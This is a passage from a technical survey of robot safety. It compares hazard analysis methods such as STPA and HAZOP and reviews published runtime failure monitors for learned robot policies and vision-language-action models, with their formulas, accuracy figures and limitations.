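Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, write that in every evaluation it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, with far fewer resources. Results on other systems are less uniform. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied both methods to the same forward collision avoidance system for cars and got similar results.

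Comparing methods by how many results they produce can also mislead. Hawkins's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* describes a study of a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. A HAZOP with seven guide words and 24 functions produced 113 hazardous malfunctions, while STPA produced over 1,000 causal factors. These figures do not show that STPA found nine times as much, because a single malfunction can have many causes.

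Published numerical comparisons of STPA with FMEA or fault trees on the same robot are hard to find. The closest robot comparison is between HAZOP-UML and preliminary hazard analysis on the walking aid. For the preliminary analysis, a safety analyst and robot experts first listed hazards in a workshop. They found six of the 16 hazards on the final list, and HAZOP-UML later found all 16. The ten it added included the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. Since the final list came from the HAZOP-UML study, the comparison can't show whether both methods missed other hazards.

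*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) uses STPA and SHARD, a relative of HAZOP, on a two-armed robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. The team applied SHARD's five guide words (omission, commission, early, late and value) to each step of the procedure, and used STPA for the actions of patients and radiographers. Many hazards came from bad timing or a misread situation rather than a broken part. For example, a radiographer might accept the patient's posture before the patient is still, so the team added a waiting period after each change of posture. The study shows how the two methods can work together, but it can't show which finds more hazards because the team deliberately gave them different tasks.

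### Criticisms and replies

The results of STPA depend on the analyst, especially in the last step, the search for causes. Hawkins calls this step the most challenging and says it has no systematic method and relies heavily on engineering experience. In *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot*, Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues (2023) found that practical examples and guidance were still scarce, and stressed the importance of using the right vocabulary.

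*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a formal procedure for writing loss scenarios. The procedure is meant to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps, and Thomas reports eight years of testing. Its fixed structure should make analysts more consistent. It can remind them to consider wrong feedback from a camera, but they still have to think of the specific conditions that would cause it.

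Another objection is that STPA gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas reply that probabilities require events that follow a stable random pattern, which software and people do not. That is a fair reason not to quote a fixed failure rate for a learned policy, but it does not help an owner decide whether to spend money on the gripper or the scanner first. Stefanakos and colleagues ranked their SHARD results by severity in words, from "annoyance" to "high". Others have added a separate calculation. For example, *Collision hazard Modeling and Analysis* (Bensaci, Zennir and colleagues, 2023) combined STPA with stochastic Petri nets, which model events with random timing, to study collisions between mobile robots. For a learned policy, the rates in such a model would still have to come from rollouts.

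No one can prove that the list of hazards is complete. Guiochet states that no single technique finds them all, and Senczyszyn and colleagues say the same of their tests. Supporters of STPA claim only that its four kinds of unsafe control action cover every way an action can be unsafe. Even if that is true, there is no limit to the number of situations in which each action would have to be considered.

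An analyst does not always need to foresee the situation, though. Someone who writes "policy moves the gripper quickly toward a hand" can require a speed limit near all hands without thinking of brown gloves. But the limit will prevent the glove accident only if the device that enforces it can recognise a gloved hand.

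## Monitors that learn only from successful runs

A policy monitor is a program that watches a learned policy run and warns when the task is likely to fail. Developers could train one on recorded failures, but failures are varied and hard to collect. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows how one policy failed at a single simulated task, putting a square nut on a peg. The nut slipped out of the gripper early or late, landed tilted in several ways, or never left the table. The paper also mentions another project that had to record about 2,000 rollouts to train its failure classifier. A classifier trained on dropped nuts may still miss tilted ones, and some failures, such as the warehouse arm hitting a person's hand, are too dangerous to stage for training data.

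Successful rollouts are easier to get, because developers already record them when they check a new policy. Several recent monitors learn only from these. Each time the policy makes a decision, they compute a score and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold set from successful rollouts. The score can measure how unfamiliar the robot's observations are, how much the policy's plan changes from one chunk of actions to the next, or how widely the policy's possible motions spread.

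### Unfamiliar observations

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced a measure of novelty to reward game-playing programs for reaching new places. It uses two neural networks. The target network $g$ has random parameters that never change. Training adjusts the predictor network $f_\theta$ until its output matches the target's on familiar data. For an observation $O$, the novelty score is the distance between the two outputs:

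$$s(O) = \lVert f_\theta(O) - g(O) \rVert$$

Suppose the target turns an image of a brown glove into the numbers (0.6, 0.3, −0.4), while the predictor, which was never trained on such an image, outputs (0.3, −0.1, −0.4). The score is 0.5, whereas for an ordinary box it might be 0.1. The target's numbers are arbitrary, but the predictor can match them reliably only on images like those in its training data.

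A powerful enough predictor could in theory copy the target everywhere, which would make the score useless. Burda and colleagues tested this by training the predictor on many handwritten zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose, so ordinary training did not produce a perfect copy. Predicting a fixed target also has an advantage over predicting the next camera image, which can be difficult even in familiar surroundings, for example if a television in view shows static.

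The monitor FAIL-Detect, from Xu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute, works best with a different novelty score, logpZO. A network $f_\theta$ learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise $Z$ with a standard normal distribution. During training, it receives a mixture of the two and predicts the direction from observation to noise:

$$f_\theta\big(O + s(Z - O),\, s\big) \approx Z - O, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

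For a new observation, the program takes one step in the predicted direction and squares the length of the result:

$$Z_O = O + f_\theta(O, 0), \qquad \text{score} = \lVert Z_O \rVert^2$$

In practice, the score measures how badly the network predicts on unfamiliar data, much as random network distillation does. At $s=0$ the network receives no information about which noise it should predict, so a perfectly trained network would predict the average, and $Z_O$ would be zero for every familiar observation. Xu and colleagues interpret a high score as a low probability under the noise distribution, which is therefore a loose interpretation.

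### Plans that change

The warehouse arm executes only the first eight of the 16 targets in each chunk, so the last eight cover the same 0.4 seconds as the first eight of the next chunk. If the scene develops as it did in training, the two sets should agree. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) use this overlap in the STAC (statistical temporal action consistency) monitor in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*.

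Two sampled plans may differ by chance, so STAC draws a batch of up to 256 at each decision and compares the whole batch with the previous one. One of its measures is the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$D = E[k(a,a')] + E[k(b,b')] - 2E[k(a,b)], \qquad k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\beta}$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are plans from the old batch, $b$ and $b'$ are plans from the new one, and $k$ is a similarity that falls from 1 for identical plans towards 0 for distant ones. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly it falls.

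In the earlier example, the gripper can pass a post 10 cm to the left or 10 cm to the right. If $\beta$ is 100 cm², two plans on the same side have a similarity of 1, and two on opposite sides have a similarity of $e^{-4}$, or about 0.02. $D$ is 0 if both batches are split evenly between the sides, and 1.96 if every old plan goes left and every new one goes right. But if the old batch is split evenly and every new plan goes left, $D$ is 0.49, even though the policy has only settled on a side.

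STAC adds up these distances from the start of the rollout and raises an alarm when the total passes a level that 95% of successful rollouts stayed below. Because it keeps a running total, it can detect slight jitter that persists.

### Variance and entropy

A monitor can also check a single batch of sampled motions. If they spread widely, the policy may have no clear plan. Variance, the obvious measure of spread, is misleading when two different motions are both right. The table compares two illustrative batches as the gripper passes the post. Positions are in centimetres from the post, and each histogram cell is 2 cm wide.

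| Batch | Sampled positions | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two good routes | Half at −10, half at +10 | 100 cm² | 1 bit |
| No clear route | Evenly over eight cells, from −7 to +7 | 21 cm² | 3 bits |

By variance, the first batch looks worse, although every plan in it avoids the post. Entropy gives the right order because it depends on how many cells the samples occupy and how evenly, and ignores how far apart the cells are. If a share $p_c$ of the samples falls in cell $c$, the entropy is

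$$\hat E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, build their action-chunk entropy on this formula. They compute $\hat E$ separately for each of the $H$ future steps in a chunk and add the results:

$$s_{\text{ACE}} = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \hat E_i$$

The cells divide the space of gripper positions, because a histogram of entire chunks would need far too many samples. A high score therefore means that the policy's samples send the gripper to many different positions. Entropy is less useful if the human operators took many slightly different routes, because the samples will then spread out in successful runs too, and the threshold has to be higher.

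### FIPER from image to alarm

Römer and colleagues combine entropy with random network distillation in a monitor called FIPER. At each decision, the policy's own image encoder turns the camera images into a shorter list of numbers, which the two distillation networks take as input. They tried raw images first, which worked much worse, probably because raw images contain a lot of detail that does not affect the task. The policy also samples 30 to 256 action chunks, depending on the task, and FIPER computes their entropy.

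FIPER then adds up each score over a sliding window of recent decisions:

$$\eta_O = \sum_{\text{last } w_O} s_{\text{RND}}, \qquad \eta_A = \sum_{\text{last } w_A} s_{\text{ACE}}$$

One odd image therefore has little effect, but a run of them does. The alarm sounds only if both sums exceed their thresholds at the same decision:

$$\text{alarm} \iff \eta_O > \gamma_{O,t} \ \text{ and } \ \eta_A > \gamma_{A,t}$$

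The thresholds $\gamma$ can change during the rollout because even a successful run has harder moments, such as a grasp. The double condition is based on the idea that a policy can often handle a new scene, and can hesitate briefly in a familiar one without failing, but is likely to fail if it hesitates in a new scene for some time.

### Accuracy in tests

All three teams report balanced accuracy, which is the average of two percentages: failed rollouts that trigger an alarm and successful rollouts that do not. Random guessing scores 50% on average.

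Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, with 3,000 rollouts each for their main type of policy. In two-thirds of these rollouts, they moved the camera up by 10 cm partway through. They also had a pair of real robot arms fold a towel and clean up a spill, with 20 to 50 test rollouts per condition. Balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real arms. These figures average the best of several scores in each setting, so a user who must choose one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy. The logpZO score was the most consistent, and random network distillation came second in simulation.

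The team tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, calibrating it on 50 successful rollouts per simulated task and 10 per real one. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for the complete monitor and for each of its two signals alone.

| Task | Test rollouts | Novelty alone | Entropy alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 400 | 59 | 65 | 66 |
| Stacking blocks | 800 | 70 | 73 | 73 |
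| Pushing a T-shaped block | 300 | 55 | 71 | 71 |
| Folding a rope, real robot | 20 | 72 | 82 | 85 |
| Pushing a chair, real robot | 20 | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Average | | 67 | 74 | 78 |

On average, FIPER caught 92% of failures but raised a false alarm in 35% of successful rollouts. Its lead over entropy alone comes almost entirely from the two real tasks, where a few rollouts determine the result. The 1,500 simulated rollouts provide little evidence that adding the novelty signal helps. Römer and colleagues chose the window lengths and threshold type that scored best across these same tasks, so FIPER would probably perform worse on a new task.

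Requiring both signals matters much more when compared with an alarm that either signal can trigger. With the same type of threshold, the either-signal alarm caught every failure but also went off in 95% of successful rollouts. With a stricter threshold, FIPER raised false alarms in 16% of successful rollouts and caught 72% of failures, and its alarms came later.

STAC's results vary more between studies. In the original test on the T-shaped block, it was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90%. Römer and colleagues reused the STAC team's published rollouts for this task and measured 71%. One important difference is that they added up STAC's distances over 15 decisions instead of the whole rollout. They argue that a running total detects failures mainly by their length. A failed rollout usually continues until time runs out, so its total keeps growing after a successful one would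 have ended, and elapsed time alone would be enough to detect many of the same failures.

FIPER still has this problem to some extent. Its best windows were 25 and 50 decisions long, but no run of the chair task lasted more than 22, so on that task both windows amount to running totals.

### When the alarm comes

Xu and colleagues' measurements of when STAC raises alarms support the objection about length. Successful rollouts of the nut task took 151 steps on average, but STAC's alarms came after an average of 352. When they replaced its constant threshold with one that changes during the rollout, the average alarm time fell to 119 steps. Alarms came earlier in all eight simulated settings, though accuracy fell in three.

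STAC also takes longer to compute than logpZO. It took 1.45 seconds per decision to generate 256 plans on the graphics card that Xu and colleagues used, compared with 0.04 seconds for logpZO. The warehouse policy makes a decision every 0.4 seconds, so STAC could not keep up on that hardware. Agia and colleagues call the extra computation negligible because a graphics card can generate the plans in parallel, and they needed only 32 plans on tasks with fewer good alternatives. Checking more often would not necessarily help. On the T-shaped block, STAC caught 95% of failures when the robot executed eight actions between plans, but 61% when it executed two, because little changes between plans made so close together.

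FIPER's alarms came after 30% of the time limit on average, counting only the failures it caught. This is earlier than STAC's 42% in the same test, but it doesn't show that the alarms preceded the failures, because nobody marked when each failure began. In Xu and colleagues' illustrated examples, FAIL-Detect's score jumped as a nut slipped from the gripper or the robot arms dropped a hammer. An alarm at that moment can prevent further damage, but it would come too late if the failure were a blow to a worker's hand.

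### Alarms at harmless novelty

A policy can succeed in an unfamiliar scene. Agia and colleagues had two simulated robots close boxes of unfamiliar sizes, and they succeeded in 41% of rollouts. Three monitors that measured only the scene's unfamiliarity raised an alarm in every successful rollout. STAC, which monitors the robots' plans instead, raised an alarm in 7% of them.

FAIL-Detect had similar trouble on real robots. When the team replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one, or started with a crumpled towel, most of its scores flagged too many successes as failures, and in some cases nearly all of them, using thresholds set from ordinary runs. Xu and colleagues say that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. That may be fair for a towel, but a warehouse owner would still have to deal with the alarms. Their alternative is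 to set a new threshold from successful runs in each changed setting, which would mean collecting new runs whenever the warehouse changes its gloves.

### Silence at confident mistakes

The opposite error occurs when a policy consistently does the wrong thing. If every sampled plan carries the box to the wrong shelf, the plans are similar and their entropy is low. If the warehouse looks as it always does, the novelty score is low too. Agia and colleagues found that STAC caught only 44% of simulated failures of this kind, such as dropping a cloth before it reached the object it should cover.

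The complete monitor, Sentinel, therefore adds a vision-language model that processes video of the rollout. The prompt includes the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model generates questions about the video, answers them and classifies whether the robot is still on course. With this addition, Sentinel detected 93% of the failures, with a 7% increase in the false-alarm rate. In 20 rollouts of a real robot pushing a chair, ten of which failed, STAC detected eight failures and the vision-language model detected nine. Together they detected all ten, with one false alarm.

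The model needs the whole video. When it was given only the latest image of the box task, it reported a failure in every rollout. In 2024 it also took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is fast enough to catch a robot taking a box to the wrong shelf but too slow to stop a gripper that will reach a person's hand in half a second.

The glove accident could also be a confident mistake. Brown gloves are new, so the novelty score might rise, but if every sampled motion leads to the glove, the entropy stays low and FIPER raises no alarm. The novelty score might also stay low, because FIPER relies on the policy's own encoder, which learned to discard details that made no difference in training. If the encoder turns a glove and a brown box into nearly the same numbers, neither the policy nor the monitor can reliably tell them apart. Xu and colleagues also noticed that their learned scores sometimes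 depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

A monitor can also miss failures that appear in the runs chosen as successful. Agia and colleagues removed rollouts in which the robots closed the box but damaged its lids, because a monitor calibrated on those rollouts would classify such damage as normal. A warehouse team would likewise have to remove every delivery in which the gripper touched a hand.

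### Comparison with a hardware residual

The momentum observer for motor faults is similar in that engineers set its threshold from healthy runs and need no data from broken motors. But the observer also uses an equation of motion, which gives the torque a healthy arm should need even in a posture that nobody has recorded. A monitor for a policy that picks up boxes has no such equation. It has only perhaps 50 successful runs, so any situation outside them looks suspicious, even if the policy can handle it.

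The equation also gives the residual a physical meaning. Unless something is pushing on the arm, a residual of 5 N·m at the elbow suggests that the elbow motor is producing 5 N·m less torque than it should. A novelty score of 0.5 could come from a glove, a shadow or a moved camera, and nobody can tell from the score alone what caused it or whether the change matters.

Monitors that use hardware residuals also make both kinds of error, but an engineer can calculate beforehand how a heavier box or a drifting encoder will affect the residuals. Developers of a policy monitor have no comparable way to calculate which of the policy's confident mistakes it will miss, so they need some failed runs to test it, even if they use none to train it.

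## Monitors trained on failed runs

Developers who test a new policy usually record its failures as well as its successes, and they can train a monitor on both. Most such monitors use the policy's internal activations as input. These are the numbers its network computes as it converts camera images into motions. The policy already produces them at every decision, so a small additional network can turn them into a failure score with almost no extra computation.

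*SAFE* (2025) tests this idea on VLAs, with a monitor meant to work on tasks outside its training data. The team first plotted the activations of π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs motions as a sequence of symbols. Activations from failed rollouts of ten different simulated tasks gathered in one region of the plot. In most of these failures, the arm's motions became unstable and the arm drifted out of the camera's view. The region may therefore show that an arm has already failed, which is less useful than a sign that it is about to fail.

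### How SAFE scores a rollout

At each decision $t$, SAFE takes the activations from the policy's last layer, just before they become a motion, and combines them into one list of numbers, $e_t$. The simpler version, SAFE-MLP, passes each $e_t$ through a two-layer network $g$, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with a function $\sigma$, and adds up the results so far:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

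Suppose the network outputs 0.1 while the warehouse arm carries a box normally and 0.9 once the box has slipped. After ten normal decisions the score is 1.0, and three decisions after the slip it is 3.7. Training minimises the following loss, where $y$ is 1 for a failed rollout and 0 for a successful one:

$$L_{\text{MLP}} = y\sum_t (t - s_t) + (1-y)\sum_t s_t$$

The loss pushes the output at every step towards 1 in failed rollouts and 0 in successful ones. Because the scores accumulate, the first step's score in a 50-step rollout is included in all 50 sums, while the last step's score is included in only one. The loss therefore pushes hardest on the opening steps, when usually nothing has gone wrong yet.

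The other version, SAFE-LSTM, uses an LSTM, the recurrent network described earlier for predicting wear. Its score stays between 0 and 1, and its loss is the standard one for classification:

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = -\sum_t \big[\,y\log s_t + (1-y)\log(1-s_t)\,\big]$$

Both versions need only one label per rollout, so labelling takes little work, but a rollout in which the arm drops a box at the last moment counts as a failure from its first step. With enough data, the LSTM would still learn the risk of failure, because if half of the rollouts that pass through some state go on to fail, its loss is lowest when the score there is 0.5. With a few hundred rollouts, it may learn mainly to recognise arms that are already stuck.

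### Results on unseen tasks

The team tested SAFE in four simulated settings. Three used LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks, with 50 rollouts per task and three tasks held out of training. The fourth used SimplerEnv, a simulator built to match recordings from real robots. Failed LIBERO rollouts run to the time limit, so a monitor could identify them by elapsed time. To prevent this, the team cut all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one.

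The main metric is the area under the ROC curve, which plots detected failures against false alarms as the threshold varies. This area equals the chance that a random failed rollout scores higher than a random successful one, so guessing gives 50 out of 100. On unseen tasks, SAFE-MLP averaged 78.0 and SAFE-LSTM 77.0. The best simple distance measure, which compares new activations with stored ones from successes and failures, averaged 73.9.

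STAC, which compares successive batches of sampled plans, averaged 65.1 across three settings, where SAFE-MLP averaged 79.5. These averages exclude OpenVLA, a policy that outputs one action at a time and so has no overlapping plans to compare. The team sampled ten plans per decision for STAC instead of up to 256. STAC scored 85.3 with π0-FAST, the best result of any method, but 47.9 with π0, slightly worse than guessing.

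SAFE performed worse on a real arm. The team collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. SAFE-MLP scored 86.8 on the tasks in its training data and 64.2 on held-out tasks, where the best distance measure scored 60.3. In plots of the real data, the activations of failed and successful rollouts did not separate clearly. The team suggests that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

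SAFE adds less than 1 millisecond per decision, whereas sampling ten plans made π0 about 1.5 times slower. In one LIBERO test with π0-FAST, SAFE-MLP flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the score must have reflected the task or the starting scene. Such a warning could be useful before a job begins, but a worker can't use it to tell when the arm is about to go wrong.

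### Training on the steps before a failure

If late recognition is too easy to learn, one remedy is to remove the late steps from the training data. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, did this with a monitor called VLA-TuG. For a failed rollout in which the failure starts at time $t_{\text{fail}}$, the training label is

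$$y_t = \begin{cases}1 & t \le t_{\text{fail}}\\ \text{left out} & t > t_{\text{fail}}\end{cases}$$

Every step of a successful rollout has the label 0. The training data leaves out the later steps of failed rollouts, because labelling them 0 would teach the network that a dropped box is normal.

VLA-TuG reads activations from the vision-language part of the policy. It separately averages the activations for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, then joins the three averages into a list of 6,144 numbers. An LSTM processes these lists in sequence, outputs a failure score, and estimates which of ten types of failure is coming, such as a failed grasp or a wrong object.

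This training requires a failure time for every failed rollout. The team had Gemini 3.5 Flash, a vision-language model from Google, label the times from video for about one cent per failure. A failure starts when the mistake that caused it first becomes apparent or, if there is no clear mistake, when a human operator would take over. If the robot behaves sensibly but runs out of time, the failure starts at the end of the rollout.

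The same labels allow a stricter test than the ordinary ROC curve, which gives full credit for an alarm that comes long after the box has hit the floor. Podolinsky and colleagues count a detection only if the alarm comes no later than the start of the failure. They average this early detection rate, $D$, over false-alarm rates $f$ from 0 to 40%:

$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{0.4}\int_0^{0.4} D(f)\,df$$

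A perfect monitor scores 100. If alarms are unrelated to failure and go off in the same share $f$ of failed and successful rollouts, then $D(f)$ is at most $f$, so the integral is at most 0.08 and the score is at most 20.

The table compares VLA-TuG with SAFE-LSTM on this measure. GR00T is a VLA from NVIDIA. The LIBERO-X rows use 218 tasks and three increasingly difficult splits, each of which holds out some of the tasks.

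| Setting | VLA-TuG, seen tasks | SAFE-LSTM, seen tasks | VLA-TuG, unseen tasks | SAFE-LSTM, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 with π0.5 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 47.9 | 34.9 |
| LIBERO-10 with GR00T | 70.5 | 74.1 | 47.4 | 51.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9 | 64.6 | 40.2 | 40.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 67.0 | 64.7 | 47.0 | 41.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8 | 62.5 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
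| Real arm | 47.6 | 44.5 | 25.8 | 25.1 |

VLA-TuG's clearest advantage on LIBERO-X is on new skills, such as pressing buttons when no training task involved buttons. SAFE-MLP does worse on these, at 23.5, but comes within a point of VLA-TuG on new combinations and beats it on new tasks.

The choice of training labels helps explain the lead on new skills. When the team labelled every step of failed rollouts as failure, as SAFE does, the VLA-TuG network's score on new skills fell from 39.0 to 21.6. When they labelled only the moments just before the failure and everything after it as failure, the score fell to 17.0. On LIBERO-10 the labels mattered much less, and with π0.5 the whole-rollout labels did slightly better on unseen tasks.

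These results suggest that much of the apparent skill of failure monitors on unfamiliar tasks comes from recognizing failures late. On new skills, VLA-TuG warned in time of 39% of failures, averaged over the range of false-alarm rates. On the real arm, both monitors scored only about 5 points above the ceiling for unrelated alarms, and their scores varied by 12 to 19 points between test splits. A warehouse owner could not rely on either monitor to warn of a failure in a job that was new to it.

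The scores also depend on the labelled failure times. When the team moved every failure time on the real arm one second later, SAFE-LSTM overtook VLA-TuG, but on LIBERO-X a shift of up to two seconds did not change VLA-TuG's rank. A robot that repeatedly misses a grasp has no single moment of failure, so some disagreement about these times is unavoidable, whether a person or a model assigns them.

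VLA-TuG's estimates of the failure type are better than guessing but often wrong. The evaluation merged rare types and gave each remaining type equal weight. At the first alarm on new skills, the top estimate was right 20% of the time, compared with 14% for always naming the same type. On unseen real tasks, the figures were 22% and 20%. The three likeliest types included the right one 56% of the time on new skills, compared with 43% for three random guesses. That might help a technician decide what to check first, but an automatic response based on these estimates would often be the wrong one.

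### Finding the start of a failure without time labels

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, have their monitor work out for itself when a failure starts. Its training data contains only the outcome of each rollout. The first part of the loss compares the highest score in a failed rollout with the highest score in a successful one:

$$L_{\text{inter}} = \max\big(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\big)$$

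With the margin $m$ set to 1, peaks of 0.7 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.7. Training can reduce this loss by raising the score at one suspicious moment of the failed rollout, without treating the whole rollout as a failure. After 50 passes through the data, a second loss term treats the steepest rise in each failed rollout's score as the start of the failure and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

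VLA-TuG's labels raise the score throughout the period before a failure, while Hide-and-Seek is designed to keep the score low until the failure begins. Hide-and-Seek should therefore be better at locating the start of a failure than at forecasting it far ahead.

Its estimates of that start are good on average. For OpenVLA, the steepest rise came 41.7% of the way through failed rollouts, while labels from the vision-language model GPT-5.2 put the start at 40.1%. Four researchers who reviewed 76 of these labels agreed with them in 90.7% of their ratings. They saw GPT-5.2's answers before judging them, which probably raised the agreement.

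On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, Hide-and-Seek had a balanced accuracy of 83.4% with OpenVLA and 89.2% with π0, compared with 77.5% and 80.1% for SAFE-MLP. On a real arm, Hide-and-Seek reached 91.4% and 97.2% on held-out tasks from two groups, although some of these tasks were very similar to the training tasks. In one pair, the robot had to put a cube into a container, and only the cube's color differed (yellow or green).

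Among the failures it detected on LIBERO-10, Hide-and-Seek raised alarms before the labelled start of the failure, by an average of 2 to 8% of the rollout's length. SAFE-MLP's alarms were late on average in three of four settings, by 27% of the rollout in the worst. An average close to zero may combine many early alarms with many late ones, so it does not show what share of failures a worker would be warned of in time. Podolinsky and colleagues measured that share for SAFE but did not include Hide-and-Seek in their comparison.

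The monitor can also help the policy avoid failures. Park and colleagues sampled several motions from π0 at each decision and executed the one with the lowest failure score. This raised the success rate on held-out simulated tests from 83.4% to 87.4%, but sampling several motions takes extra computing time that the monitor otherwise avoids.

### Forecasting the result of a planned motion

A world model predicts how a scene will change if the robot carries out a given action. A monitor that includes one can assess a planned motion before the arm executes it. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, built such a monitor in two stages. They first trained a detector that compresses the current camera images into a short list of numbers, $z_t$, and scores the risk of failure with a small network $h$. A second network $F$ then learned to predict how the planned actions $A_t$ would change that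 list:

$$\hat z_{t+H} = z_t + F(z_t, A_t), \qquad \text{future risk} = h(\hat z_{t+H})$$

$F$ also receives more detailed image features, which the formula omits. ReAP predicts only this short list, which takes much less computation than generating a future image. In most tests, the horizon $H$ was 10 control steps, which would be half a second on the warehouse arm. The training label rises steadily from 0 at the start of a failed rollout to 1 at its end. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk crosses its threshold.

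Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with other monitors on four combinations of policy and simulated tasks. The table gives averages calculated from their results. Alarm times are percentages of the rollout's length, and a missed failure counts as 100%. The last column gives the time each monitor adds to the policy's own 67 milliseconds.

| Monitor | Needs failed rollouts | Balanced accuracy | Average alarm time | Added computing time |
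|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | Yes | 80% | 41% | 14 ms for the forecast, 10 ms for the detector |
| SAFE-MLP | Yes | 70% | 59% | Too small to measure |
| FIPER | No | 77% | 60% | 158 ms |

FIPER, which combines novelty with the spread of sampled plans, was more accurate than ReAP in two of the four settings and about equally accurate in a third, even though it learns only from successful runs. ReAP's main advantage is speed. Adding the forecast to the detector made alarms earlier by 5 to 12% of the rollout's length. Part of that gain comes from having two chances to raise an alarm, but the forecast also uses the planned motion. Swapping in actions from another rollout of the same task lowered the forecast's own balanced accuracy from 76% to 67%.

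On a real two-armed robot, ReAP monitored cloth folding with a balanced accuracy of 71%, plate stacking with 90% and cube picking with 80%, compared with 69%, 89% and 68% for SAFE-MLP. Each result comes from 40 rollouts, and ReAP used a separately trained monitor for each task.

Liu and colleagues also describe two related monitors. Foresight combines forecasts over the whole rollout and takes 184 milliseconds per check. ContactGuard forecasts 30 steps ahead just before the gripper closes and takes 19 milliseconds. The two teams used different graphics cards, and nobody has yet compared these monitors with ReAP on the same tasks.

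In the glove accident, a forecast made before the motion starts could in principle show the gripper reaching the worker's hand. But if ReAP's training rollouts include no cases of the gripper hitting a hand, there is no reason to expect $h$ to give the predicted collision a high score.

### Asking a vision-language model

A developer can ask a general vision-language model whether the task is going well, without needing any failed rollouts from the robot. Park and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, giving it the video so far at each step. On LIBERO-10 with OpenVLA, its balanced accuracy was 71%, compared with 84% for Hide-and-Seek. Each answer took 2.3 seconds instead of 1 millisecond, and the warehouse gripper could travel more than a metre in those 2.3 seconds.

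The test counted a rollout as a failure if the model gave even one negative answer, which makes false alarms likely. If the model wrongly reported a failure in 1% of checks and these errors were independent, 60 checks would produce a false alarm in 45% of successful rollouts. Requiring several negative answers in a row would reduce false alarms but lengthen the delay in detecting real failures.

Models trained to judge robot videos are faster. Liu and colleagues adapted RoboMeter, which estimates how much of a task the robot has completed, and raised an alarm when progress fell below the normal range. After further training on their rollouts, its balanced accuracy was 74% with OpenVLA and 83% with π0, within a point of ReAP's detector. RoboMeter took 109 milliseconds per check, compared with 10 for the detector. It gave some failed rollouts high progress scores, perhaps because success depends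 on small visual differences, such as a slightly misplaced object.

Vision-language models may be more useful for labelling failures afterwards than for detecting them live. GPT-5.2 and Gemini had the complete video when they marked failure times, and they did not have to answer in real time. A fast monitor can then learn from their labels, as VLA-TuG does.

### How much failed rollouts add

VLA-FAIL, from Seligmann and colleagues, is a useful comparison because it needs no failures and little computing time. It combines the disagreement between successive plans, described earlier, with a distance between the policy's current activations $f$ and those on its training data:

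$$d^2 = (f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)$$

$\mu$ is the average of the training activations and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together, so a deviation increases the distance more in directions where the training activations vary little. Many VLAs start each motion from random noise, which also changes the activations. VLA-FAIL always uses the same noise sample to compute the distance, so only the observation can change the result.

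The disagreement signal is slower because VLA-FAIL averages it over time, keeping 90% of the old value at each decision. On the warehouse arm, with a decision every 0.4 seconds, the average would take about 2.8 seconds to reflect half of a sudden change. The distance doesn't need smoothing and can trigger an alarm by itself.

Seligmann and colleagues also propose a measure that combines precision (the share of alarms that are right), the share of failures detected, and the time of detection. On a real task with cups, using a policy called X-VLA, STAC had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than VLA-FAIL (0.98 versus 0.93, where 1 is perfect). But STAC's alarms came later, so it did worse on the combined measure (0.42 versus 0.28, where lower is better). VLA-FAIL was also more consistent. On a drawer task with the same policy, its precision-recall area was 0.91 and STAC's was 0.18.

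These comparisons don't establish how much a monitor gains from failed rollouts, partly because results for the same method differ between papers. For SAFE-MLP with OpenVLA on familiar LIBERO-10 tasks, Park and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 82%, while Liu and colleagues measured 69%. With π0, both teams measured 87%. The teams used different data splits and thresholds, and Liu and colleagues replaced SAFE's labels with their own rising labels. A lead of a few points in one paper is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will do better in a warehouse.

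### New tasks, new policies and new robots

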